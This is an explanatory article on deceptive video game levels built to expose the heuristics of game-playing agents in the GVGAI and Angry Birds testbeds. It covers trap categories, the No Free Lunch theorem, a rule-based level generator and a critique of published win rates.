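# Testing game-playing agents with generated deceptive levels

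## What a deceptive level is

A deceptive level is a video game level that a player who understands it can solve, but that defeats a program relying on a rule of thumb that works on ordinary levels. Researchers build such levels to find out how a program chooses its moves, which is often unclear from its score on ordinary levels. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea into video-game research with a set of small arcade games. In one of them, DeceptiCoins, two paths lead to the exit. One has a few gold coins close by, the other has more coins further along, and a wall closes behind the player on entering either. A program that heads for the nearest coin still reaches the exit, but it scores poorly and cannot go back for the other coins.

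### Agents, heuristics and generated levels

In this field, an agent is any program that chooses actions in a game. A planning agent has a forward model, a simulator that takes the current game state and a possible action and returns the next state. Before each move, the agent simulates a number of possible futures and takes the action that leads to the best one it has found. A trained agent usually works without a simulator. It plays the game many times, receives rewards (mostly changes in score), and adjusts its behaviour to take rewarded actions more often. Some programs, such as the Go program AlphaGo, combine planning with training.

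All of these agents rely on heuristics. A heuristic is a rule for choosing actions that takes little computation and usually works but is not guaranteed to, such as "head for the nearest coin". Some heuristics are shortcuts, meaning they succeed only because of a regularity in training or ordinary play that the task does not require. For example, if every training level had its exit in the bottom right corner, "go down and right" would win them all but fail on any level with its exit elsewhere.

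Procedural generation means making levels by algorithm instead of by hand. Early examples described in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) include Rogue (1980), which built a new dungeon for every game, and Elite (1984), which fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by recreating each star system whenever the player visited it. Some generators build a level in a single pass by following construction rules, while others search many candidate levels for those that score well on some measure. Experimenters benefit from the supply of fresh levels, since an agent that repeatedly meets the same few may simply memorise them.

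### The two testbeds

Most of the work on deceptive arcade games uses the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), which has run competitions since 2014. To stop entrants from engineering an agent for one game, the organisers tested every agent on games it had not seen. *General Video Game AI*, a survey by Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), reports 120 single-player and 60 two-player games in the framework, all written in a text format called the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A VGDL game has four parts. The sprite set lists the kinds of object and how each one behaves. The interaction set gives the effect of every collision, including any change in score, and the termination set gives the conditions that end the game. The mapping set assigns text characters to objects, so that a level is a grid of characters. A designer can move a coin by moving one letter, which makes it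 easy to produce two levels that differ in a single detail.

At each step, an agent receives the score, the time, its own position and resources, and the positions of the other objects. In the planning competition, it also has the forward model, with one second to set up and 40 milliseconds for each move. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the game plays an empty move; if it takes longer than 50, the agent is disqualified. Agents in the learning competition don't get the forward model, and agents in both competitions can't see the VGDL text. Planning agents can only simulate the consequences of the rules one step at a time, so Anderson and colleagues are slightly inaccurate in describing theirs as having full access to the rules.

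The other testbed is Angry Birds, a two-dimensional physics puzzle in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to kill pigs. *Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of its research version of the game. The pigs sit in or near structures of wood, stone and ice blocks, sometimes with TNT, which explodes when hit. Pigs, blocks and birds lose health in collisions and disappear when it reaches zero. An action consists of a release point, which sets the bird's flight, and a tap time, which triggers its special power in mid-air. Red birds have no power. Blue birds split into three, yellow ones accelerate, black ones explode and white ones drop an explosive egg. To win, the player must kill every pig with the birds provided, in the order given. The fixed order matters a good deal for deception, because a player who uses a black bird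 on a target that a red bird could have handled no longer has it for later shots.

### Three conditions

A level is deceptive with respect to a particular heuristic when:

1. an intended solution, meaning a sequence of actions known to the level's builder, succeeds on it;
2. an agent that follows the heuristic fails on it;
3. the same heuristic succeeds on comparable ordinary levels.

Published definitions are looser and don't explicitly require that the agent succeed on ordinary levels. Anderson and colleagues call a game deceptive if its rewards or other features lead the agent away from the best overall policy. Gamage and colleagues describe deception as a characteristic of a task that exploits an agent's biases. Their mention of biases seems to assume success elsewhere, since an agent whose rule never worked would fail without any deception. A test needs to make this requirement explicit,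 because without a comparison nobody can tell whether the deceptive feature caused the failure or the agent would have failed on any level of that size. The cleanest comparison is with a control level, which differs from the deceptive level only in the deceptive feature. For DeceptiCoins, a control level could keep the map and put the larger pile of coins on the nearer path.

"Succeeds" and "fails" also need a stated criterion. In Angry Birds, an agent succeeds if it destroys all the pigs. In DeceptiCoins, both paths end in a win, so Anderson and colleagues had to define a "rational path" for each level. For the first level of another game, DeceptiZelda, they required a win with at least ten points. A different threshold could turn some failures into passes. Gamage and colleagues also try to build levels that can be solved only in the intended way, because if some other crude tactic works,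 a pass is no evidence that the agent dealt with the deception.

A level that is merely hard does not count as deceptive when compared with ordinary levels. An agent may lose because there are too many possible moves to examine, or because nothing it does earns a reward for a long time. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with its long gaps between actions and rewards, was very hard for every algorithm known in 2018 for reinforcement learning, the usual method for training agents. The game gives too little guidance rather than misleading guidance, and a heuristic that follows rewards would do badly on any level with rewards so sparse. An unsolvable level has no intended solution, so careful and careless agents both fail.

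False information is a less obvious case. A GVGAI experimenter can make the forward model return wrong results, as earlier studies of robustness did. An agent may then lose even though its heuristic was good for the game as simulated. Anderson and colleagues deliberately leave hidden and noisy information out of their games, and Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, likewise exclude outright lying from deception. The three conditions also exclude false information, provided that "comparable" includes the quality of the information. If the simulator is accurate on the ordinary level and faulty on the other, the levels differ in the accuracy of the simulator as well as in their design.

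### Why full information is not enough

An agent with an accurate view of the game and an accurate simulator can be deceived only because its computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, it would try every possible sequence of actions, work out the expected result of each, and pick the best. GVGAI games allow up to six actions at each step. With six, there are about 60 million ten-step sequences and more than three quadrillion twenty-step sequences, far too many to try in the 40 milliseconds the agent has to choose an action.

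Real agents, and people too, therefore have bounded rationality: with limited time, memory and computation, they can examine only a few possibilities and must assume something about the rest. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead assumes that early rewards point towards later ones. One that concentrates its search around the best plans found so far assumes that good plans resemble each other. These assumptions are reasonable for most games, which is why the agents do well. But a designer who knows the assumption can build a level that violates it, and Anderson and colleagues classify their games by the assumption each one exploits. On such a level, an agent can do worse than random search. Bontrager and colleagues give the example of an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by small changes. If very bad solutions surround a very good one, random search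 is more likely to find the good one.

Anderson and colleagues conclude from this that the better an agent is at exploiting the typical properties of games, the more susceptible it becomes to levels that lack those properties. They call this conclusion counter-intuitive. It fits agents that improve by making more assumptions, but not necessarily agents that improve by computing more. An agent that looks thirty steps ahead may avoid a trap that caught it when it looked only ten steps ahead.

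Both groups of researchers also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, but it supports less of their case than it first seems to. The theorem concerns search algorithms that learn about a problem only by trying points and seeing their values. Averaged over all possible problems on a fixed set of points, all such algorithms perform equally well, provided that they never try the same point twice. For example, if each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements, and any strategy that opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of them. Using the content of the first box to choose the second doesn't improve this result, because over all eight arrangements the content of one box gives no information about another.

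The no free lunch theorem guarantees that any algorithm that beats random search on some problems has a weakness, because it must lose by as much in total on the remaining ones. It does not guarantee that any of those remaining problems looks like a game level. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) informally divides problems into nice, deceptive and random ones. The structure of a nice problem gives the algorithm the right hints, and that of a deceptive problem gives misleading hints. Random problems, by far the most numerous, have effectively no structure. Such problems are not useful for a fair test.

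The theorem also does not imply that all agents are equally good at games. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the averages are equal if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every reshuffling of each problem's values over the points. Playable levels almost certainly do not form such a set, because reshuffling the final scores over all possible sequences of moves would give unrelated scores to two games that differ by one idle step. A planning agent also sees the positions of objects, not just the values of the plans it tries, so it is doubtful whether the theorem covers it at all.

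In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020), who proved the first of these theorems, stresses that they do not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. Ordinary levels are one distribution, and a builder of deceptive levels deliberately supplies another. Limited computation can be enough to make the case for deception, but the theorems also show that no choice of assumptions is safe on every distribution.

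### Where the term comes from

The term "deception" came to games from research on genetic algorithms in the late 1980s, chiefly by David Goldberg. A genetic algorithm treats candidate solutions as strings, keeps the better ones and recombines their parts. According to Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, "deception" first described problems in which recombining good parts leads the search away from the best overall solution.

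A string of five binary digits can illustrate deception. Suppose a string earns one point for each 0, except that 11111 earns six points. The best string is 11111, followed by 00000 with five points. Yet strings that begin with 0 average 3 points, while those that begin with 1 average 2.375, and the same is true at every other position. An algorithm that chooses each digit by its average score will therefore produce 00000. Deb and Goldberg (1994), in *Sufficient conditions for deceptive and easy binary functions*, used averages of this kind to work out when a problem is fully or partially deceptive.

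Some researchers equated deception with difficulty, as Das and Whitley (1991) did in *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*, but the claim did not hold up well. Jones and Forrest's measure of difficulty, proposed in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, correctly identifies deceptive problems that are easy and difficult problems that are not deceptive. Anderson and colleagues cite the older claim when they apply the idea of deception to games, but their method does not depend on it. Their method requires only that misleading rewards are one source of difficulty, and that which agents they mislead depends on each agent's assumptions.

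### What an average score leaves out

An agent that follows a shortcut and an agent that works out each level properly will both succeed on every level where the shortcut holds. Adding more of these levels will not distinguish them. If one level in fifty breaks the shortcut, the agents solve 98% and 100% of levels, a gap that most readers would attribute to chance. A single level where the shortcut and the intended solution require different actions is more informative than all the rest.

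In the 2018 GVGAI learning competition, one test score made an agent look better than it was. Entrants could train on two levels of each game, and the organisers kept three more for the test. On one test level of the first game, a sample agent called DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action, averaged 61.5 points, while a planning agent with access to the forward model averaged 41.7. That level was very similar to one of the training levels. On the other two test levels, DQN averaged −1 and 0.3. Perez-Liebana and colleagues could see the problem because they used three test levels and reported the results separately.

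Even a separate score for each level can fail to show that an agent has learned an odd rule. Bontrager and colleagues watched recordings of a trained agent in a game about investing points. They found that after each investment, the agent ran to a far corner and waited, apparently because touching that corner had coincided with the payout during training.

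## Choosing the heuristic to attack

To build a deceptive level, a tester first has to guess how agents choose their moves. The guess can come from watching a strong agent. *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (Anderson, 2020) describes a Super Mario competition in which one entry did very well simply by computing an efficient path to the right-hand side of the screen. The organisers then added levels that trapped any agent that only tried to go right. The guess can also come from an agent's design, such as how far ahead it looks.

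Researchers have published three lists of assumptions to attack. Anderson and colleagues grouped their arcade games by three traps (greed, smoothness and generality). Bontrager and colleagues regrouped four of those games with trained agents in mind. For Angry Birds, *Deceptive angry birds* (Stephenson and Renz, 2018) describes several categories of deception based on flaws in the agents competing at the time. The lists overlap considerably, partly because they share some authors.

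### Early rewards that close off later ones

A greed trap offers a small early reward, and taking it puts a larger one out of reach. It works on agents that look only a short way ahead and act as if early rewards lead to later ones. A player who understands the level skips the small reward.

How far ahead an agent must look to escape the trap in DeceptiCoins depends on the layout. Suppose that, counting steps from the fork, the near path has two coins at steps 2 and 3, and the far path has five coins at steps 8 to 12. The agent chooses the path on which it can collect more coins within its lookahead. With a lookahead of 3 to 7 steps, it finds two coins on the near path and none on the far one. At 8 steps it finds the first far coin, but the near path still has more. The paths tie at 9 steps, and the far path looks better from 10 steps onwards. In general, if the near path has *n* coins and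 the far coins come one per step starting at step *s*, the far path looks better from a depth of *s* + *n*. Moving the far coins one step further away raises the required lookahead by one, and so does adding a coin to the near path. A tester can therefore set the required lookahead just beyond that of a particular agent, or use a series of levels to measure how far an agent looks ahead.

The position of the exits also affects which path the agent takes. Suppose the near path reaches its exit at step 12 and the far path at step 16, and the agent values a win above any number of coins. With a lookahead of 10 or 11 steps, it takes the far path. With 12 to 15 steps, it finds a certain win on the near path and none yet on the far one, so it takes the near path again. With 16 or more steps, it correctly takes the far path. Increasing the lookahead can make the result worse before improving it,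 so a tester who varies the lookahead should try more than two values.

Bontrager and colleagues list the same game, DeceptiCoins, under a different heading, "lack of hierarchical understanding". An agent that treated "walk to the end of this path" as one action would have only two options to compare. Most agents choose one step at a time, so they face a very large number of possible sequences instead. People usually see the choice between two paths easily and may not notice that the level is deceptive. The three levels in the 2019 version are increasingly large copies of this choice, so each takes more steps than the last. A trained agent has no lookahead to extend, so it has to walk the far path by chance during training. Since it starts next to the near coins, its early random moves will usually take it into the near path, where the wall then shuts it in.

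The 2018 version has more varied levels. On the second level, piranhas chase the player, who has to lure them down one path and leave by the other with at least five points. On the third level, a simple path leads to the exit and a risky one leads to many coins. A player who spends too long collecting coins gives the piranhas time to block the exit, so the aim is to get at least ten points and then stop collecting.

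The SisterSaviour level has three hostages and a scorpion. The player earns two points for killing each hostage or one for rescuing them, but can defeat the scorpion only after rescuing all three. The first killing therefore gains one extra point and forfeits the whole reward for the scorpion. Anderson and colleagues put that reward at 14 points and set the passing score at 20, but these figures are inconsistent, because three rescues and the scorpion would give only 17. Anderson's thesis gives the scorpion as 17 points, which brings the total to exactly 20.

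Butterflies uses an early win as bait. The game was already in the GVGAI collection, and it prompted the work on deception. Each butterfly is worth two points, and the player wins by catching them all. A butterfly that touches a cocoon destroys it and releases more butterflies, and the player loses if no cocoons remain. Catching all the butterflies immediately earns about 20 to 30 points. Guarding one cocoon until the butterflies have opened the others, then catching them all, earns about 50 to 60. Anderson and colleagues count any win with more than 30 points as a pass. A slow or clumsy agent may reach that score by accident, because butterflies multiply while it fails to catch them. Butterflies is therefore a riskier choice than SisterSaviour for a tester who wants a pass to show that the agent saw past the bait.

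In Angry Birds, a greedy agent aims each bird to kill as many pigs as possible. Stephenson and Renz observed that most agents looked for the best next shot and did not plan a sequence. The levels in their "non-greedy actions" category penalize this habit. In one handmade level of this type, which Gamage and colleagues reproduce, the solution is to use the black bird on a shot that kills fewer pigs. The player has to consider what each bird could do later in the sequence as well as what the current one can do now.

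### Rewards that arrive late or grow

Anderson and colleagues treat delayed rewards as a kind of greed trap, while Bontrager and colleagues split them into two types. In "delayed reward", the player acts now and receives the points later. In "delayed gratification", the points come as soon as the player acts, but the player does better by acting later.

The game Invest illustrates delayed reward. Under the 2019 rules, the player starts with no points, collects a few coins, and can then invest with three bankers by walking onto them. A banker takes a fixed sum, disappears, and returns with a larger sum after a fixed number of ticks (steps of the game clock).

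| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in ticks | Gain | Gain per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.067 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 0.133 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 0.056 |

Red earns twice as much per tick as green, and green earns slightly more than blue. But the player doesn't have to pick one, because an investment with one banker doesn't block the others. Bontrager and colleagues define optimal play as investing with everyone as often as possible. If walking took no time, the 1,500-tick limit that Anderson gives would allow 50 green, 25 red and 16 blue investments, for a total gain of 380 points. The player has to build up to this, since a negative score loses the game. With six points, the player can invest with green or blue but not red.

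A planning agent that simulates an investment sees an immediate loss of 3, 7 or 5 points, and sees the gain only if the simulation runs past the banker's delay. The payment arrives whatever the agent does in the meantime, so the only obstacle is how far ahead it simulates. A trained agent has a harder problem, because it must connect the payment with one move made dozens of ticks earlier and ignore all the moves since. The agent that ran to a far corner after each investment had connected the payment with the wrong move.

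In 2018, Anderson and colleagues listed a return of 8 for the green banker instead of 5. With a 30-tick delay, green would then gain 0.167 points per tick and overtake red. An agent that used only the green banker would have found the best single banker under one set of rules and the second best under the other. In the 2018 description, payments also arrive at a random time, although Anderson later wrote that VGDL did not allow investments with random returns at random times. The passing criteria differ too, since in 2018 an agent passed by investing any amount without losing the game. Results from the two versions should not be pooled.

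Flower is the example of delayed gratification. A seed is worth nothing at first and grows into a flower worth ten points. Collecting it at any stage starts the growth again from zero. The 2018 level has one seed and the 2019 level has several. An agent that takes every available reward at once keeps harvesting seedlings worth almost nothing, while a player who understands the game waits until each flower is fully grown. Learning makes this worse, because the flowers have less time to grow as the agent gets faster at walking round them. As in Butterflies, a slow agent can score well without understanding the game, and Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some of the higher-scoring planning agents did.

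A tester who builds a new version of Flower should check the growth rate. If a flower gained one point every ten ticks from the start, ten quick harvests would score as much as one slow harvest, so there would be no trap. Waiting scores more only if the value grows faster than that later on, or if each harvest itself takes time.

The two kinds of delay also seem to affect learning differently. Anderson reports that the same learning algorithm first got worse at Invest and then improved, while at Flower it first improved and then fell far below its starting level. He says more experiments are needed to know whether this always happens.

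### Good plans surrounded by bad ones

A smoothness trap places the best plan among many that end badly. It works on agents that search mainly around the best plans found so far, on the assumption that good plans resemble each other. Evolutionary algorithms and Monte Carlo tree search both do this. Monte Carlo tree search is a common planning method that runs many partly random simulations and tests moves more often when they have turned out well.

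In the first level of DeceptiZelda, the player can go right, pick up a key for one point and leave through a door worth one more. The other route leads up through a corridor of moving spiders to a door worth ten points. The second level removes the ten-point door and fills the dangerous route with coins, which the player must carry back to the only exit. In both levels, a player who understands the game takes the dangerous route and avoids or kills the spiders.

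A made-up example shows why sampling fails here. Suppose the corridor takes ten steps and a random move is fatal one time in three at each step. A random run survives with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so the ten-point door adds only about 0.17 points to the average. If one random run in ten reached the easy exit, which is worth two points, that exit would add 0.2. An agent that compares averages therefore prefers the easy exit. An agent that remembers its best single run would find the ten-point door after about 58 attempts on average, but spiders that move unpredictably could still make the plan fail when the agent carried it out.

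According to Anderson and colleagues, a smoothness trap differs from a greed trap because the agent is limited by the number of futures it samples instead of how far ahead it looks. Anderson's thesis gives the example of gaps in Super Mario levels. A person sees at once that they need to run and jump, but most random combinations of running and jumping end in the gap. This difference suggests a way to tell the two traps apart in practice, since more lookahead should help an agent caught by greed, while more simulations of the same length should help one caught by smoothness.

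The thesis also widens the category to include levels where the player has to do worse before doing better, for example by spending points on equipment. This makes Invest a smoothness trap as well. That stretches the term, because an agent could sample investments many times and still reject them all if its simulations ended before the investments returned any points. "Sacrifice" would describe the feature better.

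Research on evolutionary algorithms has a standard level for this purpose, a maze with a dead end near the goal. Gravina and colleagues use a version introduced by Lehman and Stanley. An evolutionary algorithm breeds small neural networks that steer a simulated robot based on its distance from obstacles and the direction of the goal. After each run, the algorithm gives the robot a score of 300 minus its straight-line distance from the goal, which assumes that getting closer in a straight line is progress. A robot at the tip of the dead end scores highly, and its descendants would first have to end their runs in lower-scoring places before they could reach the goal. A player who can see the map can reach the goal by walking away from it and around the wall.

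In the "hard" maze, which measures 200 by 200 units and has a shortest route of 360 units, the average best score under distance-based search rose quickly to around 260 and then stopped improving, with the robots stuck about 40 units from the goal. In a maze with more dead ends and a 442-unit route, distance-based search never succeeded in 100 runs. Novelty search, which evolved the same kind of robot but rewarded it for ending up where others had not been, succeeded in 85. Since this kind of robot could solve the maze, the failures came from the distance score.

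In this experiment, the heuristic is used only during the robot's training. A planning agent that tried to minimise straight-line distance during play would get stuck in the same place, unless it looked far enough ahead to cover the whole route out of the dead end and round to a point closer to the goal.

### Rules with exceptions

An agent can save effort by learning what an object does and assuming that it always does the same. In a generality trap, this assumption holds many times and then fails. In WaferThinMints, each mint earns a point, but the tenth kills the player. A player who understands this eats nine and stops. The first 2018 level has no exit, so the player waits for the time limit. The second level has an exit, which adds another trap because an agent may prefer an immediate win to collecting the remaining mints. Anderson and colleagues think this is why far fewer agents reached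 nine points there. Because the second level contains both traps, we can't tell from a low score alone which one caused it.

In the 2019 version, a waiter walks around dropping mints at random, a green bar shows how full the player is, and the player loses 20 points for dying. The waiter can trap the player and force a tenth mint on them, so the safest strategy is to eat very little until close to the end. Bontrager and colleagues needed the randomness because a trained agent could have memorised a route through a fixed layout. But the randomness means that the level also tests waiting, and that even a good strategy sometimes loses through bad luck.

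WaferThinMints can trap trained agents, as well as planning agents that learn during play what objects do and then rely on those learned rules instead of the simulator. It does not trap an agent that simulates its next move, because the simulation shows that the tenth mint is fatal. Bontrager and colleagues call this type of trap "subverted generalisation", which is essentially another name for the generality trap.

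Three of the Angry Birds categories also attack fixed rules. One, "non-fixed tap time", defeats an agent that always activates a bird's power at the same moment. In the handmade example, the player must tap the yellow bird before it hits a block, so that it strikes at higher speed. Another, "entity strength analysis", defeats an agent that treats all structures alike. Blue birds are strong against ice, yellow birds against wood and black birds against stone, and the shape and size of a structure matter too. In the example, the solution is to use the blue bird on an ice structure and the yellow bird on a wooden one.

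The "TNT" category is less uniform because its levels attack two different rules. In the handmade example, the TNT is a distraction and the player should shoot the pig, which defeats an agent that always aims at TNT. Gamage and colleagues also include levels where setting off the TNT is the solution, which defeats an agent that only aims at pigs. An agent could pass every level of one kind and fail every level of the other, so a single success rate for the category would mean little. The tester needs to record which rule each level attacks.

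### Indirect effects and blocked targets

The remaining two Angry Birds categories have no close match among the arcade games. "Rolling or falling objects" exploits the assumption that a bird has to hit a pig to kill it. In the example, the player hits a structure that collapses onto the pig. "Clearing paths" exploits the assumption that the best target is one the agent can attack now. In its example, the player uses the first two birds to remove obstacles and the third to kill the pig. The level partly resembles Invest because the first two shots bring no immediate reward. An agent that judges each shot by the pigs it kills will place no value on them.

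Stephenson and Renz emphasise sequences of shots, but a level about a falling object or the timing of a tap may need only one. Such a level tests whether the agent can predict what a shot will do. Levels that require clearing a path or taking a non-greedy action test whether it can plan several shots. An agent that predicts each shot perfectly could still fail these levels.

### Where the lists overlap

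In the table below, categories in the same row exploit roughly the same assumption, even if their levels look different. The matches for Angry Birds are looser because its categories mostly describe what a player must understand and leave the agent's assumption implicit.

| Assumption | Level feature that breaks it | What a player who understands it does | Anderson and colleagues | Bontrager and colleagues | Stephenson and Renz |
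|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best score soon leads to the best final score | A small early reward closes off a larger one | Gives up the early reward | Greed | Lack of hierarchical understanding | Non-greedy actions |
| An available reward is worth taking at once | The reward grows if left alone | Waits | Greed | Delayed gratification | None |
| A useful action pays off quickly | A cost comes first and a larger gain later | Accepts the cost | Greed | Delayed reward | Clearing paths |
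| Good plans resemble other good plans | The best plan lies among fatal ones | Follows the narrow safe route | Smoothness | None | None |
| An object or action always has the same effect | The effect changes with number, timing or material | Checks the conditions first | Generality | Subverted generalisation | Entity strength; non-fixed tap time; TNT as a distraction |
| Only a direct hit helps | Another object or an explosion must do the damage | Starts the chain of events | None | None | Rolling or falling objects; TNT as a tool |
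| Heading straight for the target is progress | A wall or obstacle lies in between | Goes round it or removes it | None | None | Clearing paths |

The maze belongs in the last row, but it also resembles a smoothness trap because positions with poor scores surround the path to the goal.

A tester can also target other assumptions. Anderson and colleagues mention agents with a built-in reward for curiosity, which helps in games where points are rare. A level that punishes exploration could turn that reward into a weakness. Novelty search, which did so well in the maze, might be vulnerable to something similar. Anderson's thesis describes an older case from planning research, the Sussman anomaly. Programs that split a goal into subgoals and pursued them one at a time failed on it, because achieving either subgoal undid the other.

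### Levels or pairs of level and agent

Some of the published category names, such as "clearing paths" and "TNT", describe the contents of a level, while others, such as "lack of hierarchical understanding", describe something missing from an agent. This is one reason the same game appears under several headings. The 2018 paper classes Invest as a greed trap, the 2019 paper uses it as an example of delayed reward, and Anderson's thesis lists it under both greed and smoothness. The thesis also lists DeceptiCoins under both greed and generality, presumably because the rule that coins are worth collecting usually holds but fails in that game.

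Treating the categories as descriptions of levels has some merit. Anyone with a map of DeceptiCoins can confirm, without knowing which agent will play, that the near coins close off the larger pile. A generator needs such a description to work from. In *Deceptive Level Generator*, Zafar, Mujtaba and colleagues used greed, smoothness and generality as the types of trap for levels in a large set of GVGAI games.

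Whether a level is deceptive depends on the agent as well as the map. The invented DeceptiCoins layout defeats an agent that looks five steps ahead, but not one that looks ten steps ahead and counts coins. WaferThinMints deceives a trained agent but not a planner that checks its next move. The maze defeats one way of scoring robots but not another. Gamage and colleagues note that the Angry Birds deceptions do not affect all agents equally, though no agent that Stephenson and Renz tested could handle every category. Anderson and colleagues similarly say that difficulty is at least partly "only well defined in regards to a specific AI".

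Deception is better understood as a property of a level and an agent together. A tester should therefore write down both the level's feature and the kind of agent it should deceive before running anything. The label "greed trap" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable prediction would be that a level with two near coins, and far coins reachable from step 8, should defeat any agent that maximises coins over fewer than ten steps. A tester could disprove this by running an agent with a known lookahead.

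## Placing traps by layout rules

The simplest generators of deceptive levels sort a game's objects into types and fill a grid by rules about where each type goes. Zafar and colleagues built one for GVGAI games in 2018. It makes each level in a single pass without running an agent on it, so it can quickly produce levels for many games but doesn't check whether a player can win them.

The generator runs inside a framework that Khalifa, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2016) introduced in *General Video Game Level Generation*. The framework supplies the game's objects and the effect of every collision between them. A generator can use this information to identify solid objects, which block the avatar (the figure the player controls); harmful objects, which kill it; and collectible objects, which disappear when the avatar touches them. In the GVGAI version of Zelda, the walls are solid, the monsters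 are harmful and the key is collectible. The player wins by taking the key to a door and earns a point for each monster killed with a sword.

### The greedy and smoothness layouts

All the layouts use a 12-by-12 grid. In the greedy layout, row 3 is a dividing strip that holds the avatar, the goal and walls. The small part above the strip mixes collectible and harmful objects, while the large part below has collectible objects but no harmful ones. Zafar and colleagues describe one part as "slightly larger" than the other, but there are nine rows below the strip and only two above. The program also picks a random number, presumably to choose between two versions of the layout, but their pseudocode covers only one version.

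The greedy layout is a weak greed trap. An agent that goes for a collectible object among the harmful ones loses the chance to collect everything else only if it dies, whereas taking the near coins in DeceptiCoins always puts the far ones out of reach. The layout therefore tests whether the agent can judge or survive danger at least as much as whether it can give up an early reward.

For the smoothness layout, the program moves the strip to row 6. One side has a safe route, with the avatar close to the collectible objects and the goal, and the other has a longer route with both collectible and harmful objects. The idea resembles DeceptiZelda, where Anderson and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the agent completed the dangerous route. Zafar and colleagues instead report wins and average scores without setting a passing score. If the safe route leads to the goal, an agent that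 is lured into taking it still gets a win.

### Two lessons and an exception

The generality layout needs three levels in sequence. In the first two, harmful objects stay away from the goal, so the agent learns that fighting them is pointless. In the third, the program puts them next to the goal. An agent that still acts on the earlier lesson should fail.

The pseudocode for this layout needs some interpretation. It calculates three heights, all equal to 4, and then compares each row's number with them. Taken literally, this would put the avatar in row 4 and leave the collectible and harmful objects out. Three bands of four rows each fit the written description better. A teaching level for Zelda might then look like this, with `A` for the avatar, `+` for the key, `g` for the door, `1` for a monster and `w` for a wall:

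```
wwwwwwwwwwww
w....A.....w
w..........w
w..........w
w..........w
w...+....g.w
w..........w
w..........w
w..........w
w..1....1..w
w..........w
wwwwwwwwwwww
```

The player can take the key and leave without going near a monster. For the third level, the program would move the monsters beside the door, so the player has to kill them or slip past.

Zelda is not ideal for this lesson. Killing a monster earns a point, so an agent that follows the score has a reason to fight from the start. The monsters also wander, and one may reach the door during a teaching level.

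A more serious problem is that the trap works only on agents that carry something over from one level to the next. Most planning agents work out their moves afresh from the current state. Anderson and colleagues point out that tree search does not in itself generalise from one state to another. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless list generality as a weakness of two planning agents, NovTea and CatLinux. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, both agents passed all 20 of their runs on the first level of WaferThinMints, the game built to catch overgeneralisation. They seem more likely to have lost the third level because monsters were next to the goal than because they had learned to ignore monsters. An experimenter could check this by running the third level with and without the two teaching levels before it. If the results are the same, the agent did not fall for a generality trap.

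### The experiment

Zafar and colleagues went through all 91 games in the framework and judged that 31, including Zelda and Roguelike, suited their layouts. The other games had problems such as unplayable levels, too few resources, or no suitable environment for the trap.

They tested the generator on five games: Zelda; Catapults, where the player uses catapults to cross water; CakyBaky, where the player collects ingredients in order while angry chefs chase them; DigDug, where the player digs for gems and gold; and SolarFox, where the player steers a spaceship that cannot stop. Each game had five levels: three for the generality sequence, one smoothness level and one greedy level. Ten agents played them, with the results below. The wins out of 25 are inferred from the percentages.

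| Agent | Method | Win rate | Wins out of 25 | Mean normalised score | Listed weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number27 | Portfolio of methods | 52% | 13 | 0.60 | Smoothness |
| thorbjrn | Monte Carlo tree search | 40% | 10 | 0.71 | Greed |
| OLETS | Optimistic planning | 40% | 10 | 0.63 | Smoothness, greed |
| NovelTS | Tree search | 28% | 7 | 1.0 | Greed |
| sampleRS | Random search | 28% | 7 | 0.96 | Greed |
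| sampleRHEA | Evolutionary algorithm | 28% | 7 | 0.80 | Greed |
| NovTea | Tree search | 20% | 5 | 0.40 | Generality, greed |
| CatLinux | Genetic algorithm | 20% | 5 | 0.33 | Generality, greed |
| sampleMCTS | Monte Carlo tree search | 16% | 4 | 0.45 | Greed |
| sampleOneStep | One-step lookahead | 8% | 2 | 0.13 | All |

One-step lookahead was always likely to come last. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, it simulates each available action once and picks the best using a formula that rewards raising the score and moving closer to doors and other characters. When the other characters are monsters, that formula can lead the agent into danger on any level, deceptive or not.

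Random search did surprisingly well, matching the evolutionary agent with 7 wins and beating the sample tree search. The agent simulates 24 random sequences of 20 moves and plays the first move of the best one, as in the version that Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested in *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*. Either the traps hurt the more selective agents, as the theory of deception predicts, or 25 levels are too few to rank the agents.

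### How much the win rates can support

Zafar and colleagues write that they ran each agent several times on each level, but their figures look like one result per agent per level. They report 250 plays, which matches ten agents playing each of 25 levels once (five games with five levels each). Every win rate is also a multiple of 4%, or one win in 25. They may have combined the repeated runs into a single win or loss, or the statement about repeated runs may be wrong.

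If each agent had 25 results, the 95% confidence interval for Number27's 52% win rate is roughly 34% to 70%. For the two agents that won 40%, it is about 23% to 59%, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 13 wins and 2. These intervals treat the levels as independent, but the levels come from only five games, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Gaina and colleagues ran each version of their agents 20 times on each of five levels, which gave them 100 plays per game instead of 5.

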